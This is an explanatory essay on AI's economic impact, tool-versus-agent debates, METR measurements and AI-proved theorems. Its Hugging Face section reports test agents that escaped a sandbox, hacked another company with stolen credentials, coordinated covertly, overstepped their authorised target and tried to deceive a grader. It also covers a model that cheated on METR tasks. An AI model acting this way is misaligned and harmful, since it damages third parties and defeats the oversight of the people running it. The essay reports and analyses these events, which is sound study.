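| Stone | Tools | Tens of thousands of years or more | Under 0.01% |
| Agricultural | Farming | About 10,000 years | A fraction of 1% |
| Industrial | Engines | Under 300 years so far | Single digits |
| Intelligence | AI | Perhaps decades | 10% or more |

The last row is a forecast. An economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years.

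In this ranking, AI is above electricity, but farming and the engine are still precedents for it. If AI starts a new age, lessons from the industrial age could mislead people. Someone in 1700 who studied ten thousand years of farming would have concluded that growth is always slow, and would have been wrong about the next three centuries. But Crawford's pattern contains only two earlier transitions, which is very little evidence for a third.

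A more direct reason he ranks AI so high is its effect on research. Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for the light bulb filament, and Selman Waksman's process for finding antibiotics involved screening more than ten thousand strains of microbes. If AI made searches like these easy, he argues, it would speed up invention even if it never had an original idea. Unlike cross-breeding corn, which improved only corn, AI would be a method of invention that applies to nearly every field.

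### What happens when labour drops out

Crawford explains the faster growth with an equation from economics. In a common textbook version, a country's output is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity, which rises as technology improves. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, its output rises by only 26%, because each worker can make use of only so many machines.

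If AI and robots could do all the work, labour would drop out of the equation, which would become Y = AK. Doubling the machines would then double output, and people could use part of it to build more machines.

Suppose people invest a fifth of what the economy produces, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If A is 0.4, every $100 of capital produces $40 of goods. People invest $8 of this, and $5 of that replaces worn-out capital, so the economy grows by 3% a year. If better technology doubles A to 0.8, the same capital produces $80 of goods, people invest $16, and growth rises to 11%.

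A larger economy can also pay for more research, so A keeps rising and growth keeps speeding up. Crawford expects this to continue until people have the best technology physics allows. After that, the economy would grow at a constant rate for as long as it could add capital. He quotes the economist Chad Jones, who said the result "sounds like the plot of a science fiction novel".

The equation Y = AK depends on a stronger assumption than the rest of the chapter. Crawford tells readers they don't have to believe AI will do every human task, since engines changed the world even though they still can't do everything a horse can. Automating only some tasks is enough for a very large change, but the equation holds only if production needs no human work at all. If one essential step still needs a person, that step becomes the bottleneck. Crawford is appropriately tentative, saying only that "perhaps"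 capital alone will drive production.

### Why he still expects decades

Crawford expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Farming spread at about a kilometre a year. Inventors built steam engines in the early 1700s, but horses still pulled most ploughs and carriages two centuries later. He argues that each new age has to begin with the tools of the old one, so for now AI spreads only as fast as people can adapt it to each job. He also cites obstacles listed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including missing data, slow physical experiments, and social constraints.

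The qualifier "for now" is important because AI, unlike electricity, might do much of its own installation. Crawford's own table supports this caution, since each age in it was far shorter than the one before. He wonders whether the intelligence age will last only decades. If so, it could be nearly over by the time the transition into it is complete.

### A hundred assistants each

Crawford uses energy to show what plentiful intelligence would be like. A labourer's muscles deliver about 100 watts, and Americans use about 10,000 watts per person, so each has the equivalent of 100 servants working day and night. He then asks when each American could also have 100 assistants for mental work.

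He assumes that a human brain does about one petaflop/s, or a million billion calculations a second. At the end of 2024, all the NVIDIA chips in use could do an estimated 3.9 million petaflop/s, and the total was doubling every ten months. A hundred assistants for each of 340 million Americans would take 34 billion petaflop/s, about 8,700 times as much. At that rate, the total would reach this level in late 2035, after just over 13 doublings, or about 11 years.

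Crawford's date is roughly 2037. It differs because he assumes, in a note at the end of the chapter, that the United States has only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. American computing power then starts at 1.56 million petaflop/s and needs to double 14.4 times, which takes 12 years. He adds that counting other makers' chips, such as Google's, would make the date earlier.

The weakest number in the calculation is the estimate of the brain's computing power, but it has little effect on the date. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Crawford assumes, the date slips by less than three years, because the doubling time is only ten months. The date depends much more on whether the doubling can continue. The H100, a leading NVIDIA chip of 2024, did about one petaflop/s and drew about 700 watts. A hundred of them would use 70,000 watts, seven times as much energy as an American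 now uses for everything. Chips would therefore have to become many times more efficient by 2037. Crawford expects engineers to solve such problems as they come up, because people are "problem-solving animals".

The calculation shows when the hardware might exist, but computing power alone doesn't provide useful assistants. Crawford himself says the transition will be more complicated than building data centres.

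### Managers, then a board of directors

Crawford expects people to move into higher-level roles as AI takes over the work below them. He predicts that programmers will lead teams of AI programmers and writers will edit AI journalists. Once AI can do those jobs too, he expects many more people to become chief executives, since a chief executive with AI staff won't have to recruit or motivate anyone. When AI can also run the company, he thinks people will still own it, and humanity will be "the board of directors for the economy and the world".

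He tests this against "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Like Buterin, they worry that people could lose control simply by handing over more and more work to AI. People might end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and might not even be able to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI's work to become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee, and think laws could become incomprehensible too.

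Crawford replies that AI can help people keep up. One AI can test another's code or check its calculations, and AI can explain laws that most people already need a lawyer to understand. He wants companies to use several different models, because an AI might not report a copy of itself. As Crawford notes, Alvin Toffler warned in 1965 that rapid change would overwhelm many people, but people then could not hand their decisions to a machine.

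Crawford's experience in 2026 supports part of the prediction. *As we may vibe*, his March essay on The Roots of Progress, describes six weeks of programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent. A year earlier he had directed an AI tool in detail, but now he acted as the manager. The agent built him a to-do list, a monitor for his institute's websites, and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He wrote that software engineers were moving into management, as he had predicted.

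The same essay shows how hard the job could be. Three or four agents kept him fully occupied, yet he expects each person to have a hundred assistants. He could put AI managers between himself and the agents, but then he would see less of the agents' work. When he started, Claude wasn't writing automated tests, which he considers a very basic practice. He noticed because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry. If AI does the work that beginners learn from, it isn't clear how the next generation of managers will develop that judgement.

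He came close to making this point in June, when he explained on his blog why he doesn't let AI draft his essays. He learns from researching and writing them, and he thinks he couldn't be a public intellectual without that, even if AI could produce perfect essays for him. A board that never does any of the work would also miss what it could learn from doing it.

People may also not want to supervise AI. In February Crawford quoted Anthropic research on users who ask Claude what to do and accept the answer with little resistance. In the manifesto he cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, who reports that students learn less when they use ChatGPT without guidance, because by default it does the work for them. With a teacher's guidance and good prompts, it can help them learn more. Crawford concludes that companies have to design AI for active users, and that otherwise people "may well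 be disempowered". So he accepts that Kulveit's outcome is possible, and his image of a board of directors is partly a goal rather than a forecast.

Another difficulty with the equation Y = AK is that workers earn nothing, because all the income goes to the owners of capital. In the version with labour, workers typically earn about two-thirds of income. Directors answer to shareholders, and someone who has lived on wages and owns no shares would have no vote. Crawford writes that "we will still be owners", but this is true only of people who own capital. AI can help people understand the economy, but that won't give them a claim on the economy's output.

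### Safety in layers

Crawford's other essays of 2026 return to risk. In *How to tame a complex system*, published on The Roots of Progress in January, he argues that people can protect themselves from things they can't predict. Nobody knows when the next flood will come, but engineers can find out how high floods get and build levees higher than that. This method depends on knowing the range of what might happen, which is hard to know for an AI that keeps gaining new abilities.

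*No silver bullet*, from later that month, applies the history of fire safety to AI. For centuries, great fires destroyed large parts of cities. People ended them with a combination of better pumps and hydrants, alarms, electric light, brick buildings, product testing and building codes, not with any single invention. Crawford expects AI safety to come about in the same way, and he criticises safety researchers who reject any measure that wouldn't stop the most powerful AI imaginable.

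Layers of safeguards are powerful when they fail independently. If five safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and their failures are unrelated, a danger gets past all five once in 100,000 times. But an adversary, unlike a fire, could look for a single trick that defeats them all. Cities also learned from repeated disasters, adopting rules on exits and doors after deadly fires at a Chicago theatre in 1903 and a New York clothing factory in 1911. Crawford acknowledges the worry that an AI disaster might be too large to learn from, but he doesn't say how layers would deal with it. His advice is still sound for smaller dangers, and partial measures are worth having even if they can't stop the worst case.

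### Whether the three answers conflict

Crawford's answers mostly address different questions. In 2023 he asked what could make AI uniquely dangerous, in 2024 what governments and companies should do about it, and in 2025 how much it would change the economy. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that AI will matter as much as farming, that it might one day act against people, and that testing and monitoring are the best response for now. *Four lenses* already used several comparisons side by side. His practical advice, to go ahead with precautions, has hardly changed.

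Crawford also continued to worry that AI could become an adversary. In February 2026 he discussed an Anthropic paper suggesting that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated accidents. But he noted that AI was rapidly becoming more coherent, which would make it better at pursuing a wrong goal, and he remained as worried about that as before.

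That is hard to reconcile with the workers in the manifesto, who do "whatever you ask" and are every manager's dream. Crawford does call for audits there, and says people should fire an AI that performs badly. A human board can fire a chief executive because the bank, the courts and the security guards will follow its instructions, but in the economy Crawford describes, AI would do much of their work too.

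## Software agents in 2026 and the Hugging Face incident

Crawford has described AI both as a worker that does whatever people ask and as an adversary with plans of its own. By 2026 companies were selling AI that sends email and spends money for its owners, and one company's AI had broken into another company's computers during a test. People who worry about AI had argued since 2012 about whether it would be a tool or an agent.

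### The proposal to build only tools

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them, so the driver decides whether to take one. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. An agent would also carry out the plan itself. He suggested that people could build very powerful AI as a tool, so that someone would see each plan before it was carried out.

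Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that users would prefer agents because agents do more. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm whose AI acts directly will beat a firm whose AI only gives advice. Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that waits for people to give it material. Keeping AI as a tool would therefore require everyone to turn down a better product.

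Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether powerful AI would be a single agent. In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), he described a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. A service could be far better than any person at its task and could work without supervision, but it would stop once it delivered the result. No system would need a lasting aim. Companies run AI in a similar way today, in millions of separate sessions, and the safety of this arrangement depends partly on the sessions staying separate.

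### How an agent works

A present-day agent is a language model plus a fairly simple program that runs it in a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train to York on Friday for under £40. The program sends the model this request and a list of available actions, such as searching the web, opening a page or paying. The model outputs text that names an action, perhaps a search for trains. The program runs the search, adds the result to a record of the task and sends the record to the model, which outputs the next action. The loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

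The model produces only text. Without the loop, it would suggest a train and stop, which would make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. So whether a model is a tool or an agent depends partly on how people connect it to other software. Training matters too, because companies now reward models for completing long tasks inside such loops, which makes the models more persistent.

Unlike an agent, an ordinary program can book a train only if a programmer has written down the steps. If the railway's website is down, the agent may try another site, phone a ticket office if it can, or give up, and its owner may not know which until afterwards.

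### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and record how long each takes. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fit a curve to its results. In its simplest form the curve is

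p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

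In June 2026 METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about five times GPT-5's, with a likely range of 5 to 40 hours. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating as failure. Counting it as success raises the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a range too wide to be useful. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers reliable, and it warns that its tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours well.

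A steady exponential line on METR's graph can also represent quite uneven progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

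In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

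Companies are selling agents despite their weak judgement. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts their owners connect, and they can start tasks without a specific request. OpenAI launched them in September for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, as *Fortune* reported. Branwen's argument about money explains the appeal of agents that act on their own, because an assistant that needs approval for every email saves its owner little time.

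### What happened at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do. It ran them in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got in using stolen credentials and other flaws. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test.

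Hugging Face told The Record that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI's later technical report describes a deeper intrusion, in which the intruder gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and obtained copies of four private code repositories. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the AI had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

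OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so the incident is less surprising than it would have been during an unrelated task, but they went beyond what it had asked for. Each agent's instructions told it to use only the flaw it had been assigned, and warned that any other method would count as failure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found during six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group.

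OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Some coordinated the others and assigned them tasks. These were separate services of the kind Drexler described, but they had joined up without anyone planning it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

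Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and expected a grader to check how they got each answer. So they set out to fool the grader, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked.

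OpenAI wasn't running any such check. An agent could have passed by handing in the answer it already had.

In its July statement OpenAI said the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think information about the grader mattered more. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most were interested in both. These counts are rough because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them. Those readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

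The transcripts include the reasoning that the models write out before they act, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

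### What people decided

The agents chose Hugging Face, but people had several chances to stop them. OpenAI reports that in late May, during training, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the software service offline, and investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, when the leaders handling the problem didn't yet understand that the agents were working together. By 8 July agents were using a different route.

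Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems, and then stopped the tests. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

OpenAI had also rewarded the habits behind the attack. In one training exercise, it asked an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

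After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reported 0% for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The company has an obvious interest in that result, and a model can do well on a test based on one incident but still misbehave in other situations. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Reuters, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The problem had returned within months, but this time OpenAI caught it before release. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

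### The case against calling AI an agent

In March 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that people misunderstand large AI models by thinking of them as intelligent agents. They called the models a cultural and social technology, a new way for people to use what others have learned, and compared them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarises an enormous amount of human writing, much as a market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know.

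This is a good account of where the models' abilities come from. The agents in the July attack relied on published research and on techniques that human hackers had developed, and their messages resembled those between coworkers, with assignments, vetoes and appeals to keep a promise. But knowing where an ability came from doesn't let us predict what a system will do with it once someone runs the system in a loop with a network connection. Comparing AI to a bureaucracy comes closer to treating it as an agent than comparing it to print does, because a bureaucracy acts. Toner compared AI to a bureaucracy for much the same reason.

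Anoush Margaryan, who studies learning at work, objects that calling AI an agent hides who is responsible for it. Describing the July incident as "the AI hacked Hugging Face" leaves out the people who switched off the safeguards, let the June run continue and restarted the tests in July.

But something can be an agent even if someone else is responsible for what it does. An employer usually has to pay for damage an employee does at work, but that doesn't make the employee a tool. The word "tool" can also mislead. Someone who heard that OpenAI had used a tool to break into Hugging Face would assume that a person at OpenAI had picked the target.

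### Autopilots, trading programs and companies

People use "agent" to mean at least three things: something that acts without supervision, something that pursues an assigned goal in ways nobody foresaw, and something that has goals of its own. Older machines and institutions fit some of these meanings.

An autopilot can hold a plane's course for hours without a pilot touching the controls, but engineers decided in advance how it should respond to each change. Trading programs also act without supervision, sometimes too fast for anyone to intervene. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders, which cost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The software was repeating an error rather than searching for a new way to make money.

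Companies are a closer match. Governments required carmakers to pass emissions tests, and Volkswagen passed them with software that detected when a car was being tested and cut emissions only then. American regulators exposed this in 2015. Like the agents at OpenAI, Volkswagen passed the test but defeated its purpose. Companies also pursue aims that no customer or lawmaker gave them, such as their own survival.

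| | Acts unsupervised | Finds unforeseen means | Has its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Yes | No | No |
| Trading program | Yes | Sometimes, within a market | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| AI agents of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not established |

Auditors, courts and company law are a real precedent for living with powerful agents, as a supporter of the normal-technology view could argue, but they work through people. A company can't cheat unless its staff go along with it, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Those who go along also risk prison. The hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had no careers or families to lose, and none of them told a human.

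### What the evidence supports

AI agents act without supervision, as Dots do every day. Autopilots did so decades ago, so this alone doesn't make AI different in kind.

The evidence that agents pursue a goal by unforeseen means is also strong. METR saw this in its own tests, and it happened on a large scale in the July attack. AI doesn't have to be alive to do this, though Andreessen thought it would have to be before it could have goals. In 2026 agents did this on other people's computers, whereas earlier cases were mostly in small, closed settings. In 2016, for example, a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

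This weakens one lesson from earlier technologies, that people can fix a fault and move on. A boiler can't work around a repair, but after OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, agents were using another within two days. Still, the early mistakes were ordinary, and people ended the attack with ordinary measures, by cancelling credentials and shutting machines down. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to monitor AI and limit what it can reach, even if "tool" no longer describes what is being monitored. Casper concluded from the incident that only a truism in their essay still holds, but a break-in during a laboratory test is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or insurers will change.

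The evidence doesn't establish that AI has goals of its own, which it would need to become the rival species Buterin fears. The agents were working to pass a test that OpenAI had set. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in falsifying their records, but nearly always to fool the automatic grader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

These agents' teamwork is harder to explain, because nobody had told them to help each other. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its models to collaborate in other settings, and the agents may also have treated each other's messages as instructions. Under either explanation, people had created this behavior by accident.

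In this incident, it is hard to separate the goal the agents were given from a goal of their own. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, and its instructions ruled out other methods. The agents pursued a passing mark instead, because training had rewarded success more reliably than it had punished cheating. A goal that came from training could still be the agents' own, just as people call many ambitions their own that came from their upbringing. Stronger evidence that a model has its own goals would be an aim that it kept up across unrelated tasks and protected when people tried to change it. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to look for a wider pattern, and they couldn't run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had already closed off access to it.

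## The mathematical proofs of 2026

In the months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, other AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs are the strongest evidence so far that AI could replace human inventors, because the results are new and anyone can check them.

### Methods of invention

Economists were studying inventions that lead to more inventions long before AI. In 1957 Zvi Griliches asked why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid corn years before farmers in others. To make a hybrid, breeders fertilise corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line is uniform, and then cross two of the lines. The offspring grow more vigorously than either parent. But a hybrid bred for Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Alabama's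 farmers started planting hybrids about ten years after Iowa's. Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing".

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied this idea to AI in "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation" (2018). A method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Cross-breeding transformed farming and little else. Lenses were both, because they went into spectacles for ordinary people and into microscopes and telescopes for scientists. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern thought deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, might be both, and that its effect on research might be larger than its effect on existing industries. They were thinking mainly of AI that makes predictions for scientists, such as which molecules will stick to a given protein, with a scientist still asking the question and judging the answer.

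Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed in 2012 that people build AI as a tool, asked in his 2021 essay series "The Most Important Century" what would happen if AI could do all the work of advancing science and technology. For most of history, he argued, better technology let the world feed more people, and more people had more ideas, so progress sped up. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because people can run as many copies of a program as they have computers for, and the copies could invent better computers. He put the chance of AI this powerful at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

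Karnofsky's argument requires AI to automate research as a whole. If AI did 80% of the work in a field instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research in that field would go five times as fast, and making the AI better at its 80% would not speed it up further. So the proofs of 2026 support his argument only to the extent that other research resembles mathematics.

### Parts of an inventor's job

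An AI could do some parts of an inventor's job and not others. It could carry out steps a person assigns, solve a whole problem a person gives it, or choose which problems are worth solving.

Computers have carried out assigned steps in mathematics for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Their computer checked nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, but they had worked out themselves why checking those arrangements was enough to prove the theorem.

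In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra from the 1930s. The program searched through the consequences of a few short equations for about eight days. This worked because the whole problem could be stated in those equations, which is rare in mathematics. McCune's program therefore solved an open problem long before AI did, but it could not have attempted the problems that AI solved in 2026.

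### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x (the natural logarithm of x) is prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are below x. Up to a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in such estimates to the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. He guessed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these inputs all lie on a single line, which is now called the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that if he was right, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from the estimate. For primes up to a million, the hypothesis guarantees an error below 550.

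Mathematicians had agreed for over a century that the problem mattered, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works for Anthropic, tried to solve it with an unreleased version of Claude.

Alpöge described who did what in his announcement of 20 November, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had set himself and Claude the task of combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and he found the real setting that resembled it. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". His example starts from Stepanov's solution to a related problem, which used an argument in which some points count more than once. It is hard to find an equivalent among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude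 suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links.

On this account, a person and an AI shared the key ideas. Alpöge's employer sells Claude, which may have inclined him to praise it, though he also had a reason to claim more of the credit for himself. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, likewise reports that the proof seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding it, unlike other recent results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the more than 370 results OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt, according to a summary in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

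The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the AI results but one of the weaker examples of AI replacing a mathematician, because an expert chose the direction and Claude did much of the solving once it was given a problem.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

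Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself. Then if a = i + i and b = j + j, they give i + j as the number that, added to itself, equals a + b. Lean checks that (i + j) + (i + j) equals a + b, using only its rules and results it has already checked. If they give i + j + 1 instead, or leave out a step that Lean can't fill in, the proof fails. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has far more steps, but each one is just as explicit.

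A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check of each proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that relying on one piece of software is risky, so users also run their proofs through separate checkers, hoping that no two have the same bug.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers checked Alpöge's code in about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's, which rules out the possibility that someone changed a definition to make the statement easy to prove. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them, including Breitner's con-leche,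 come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument that comes with it. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's announced result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Alpöge released it only as Lean code.

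Mowshowitz reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alpöge had said that written versions of the original ran to more than 250,000 pages. At the same number of lines per page, the new version would take about 1,100 pages, which a determined mathematician could read.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can solve some problems far faster than ordinary ones, usually by exploiting a hidden pattern in the data. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, for example, factors large numbers by finding how often a sequence of numbers repeats. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could have an exponential advantage on random data, which almost never contain such patterns.

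PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the question in terms of how many times a computer has to look at its data, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits at once. After T looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, and no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. To imitate the quantum computer, an ordinary one has to estimate this polynomial while reading only a few bits.

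PSI's example has four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible strings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which happens half the time, so the influence of x₁ is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02. An ordinary computer should read x₄ first. If x₄ is 1, the chance of "yes" is between 0.6 and 0.9, whatever the other bits are.

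Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that, no matter how long the string, every polynomial of this kind has an influential bit like x₄ unless it hardly varies. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, find the most influential one that remains, and continue until it has nearly settled the answer. It needs more looks than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November. Its research system ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. The proof builds on earlier ideas from human mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

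Lean accepted the proof, and people have understood it too. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August, read the full proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. They told PSI that the proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way".

This is a much clearer case of AI solving a given problem than the Riemann hypothesis is. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led PSI's effort, but the company says the system found the proof. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it is less clear how much credit belongs to PSI's own software and how much to Anthropic's model.

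Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. The result rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts already doubted, and Shor's algorithm works as well as before, so he corrects a widely shared claim that the result ended the dream of quantum supremacy.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

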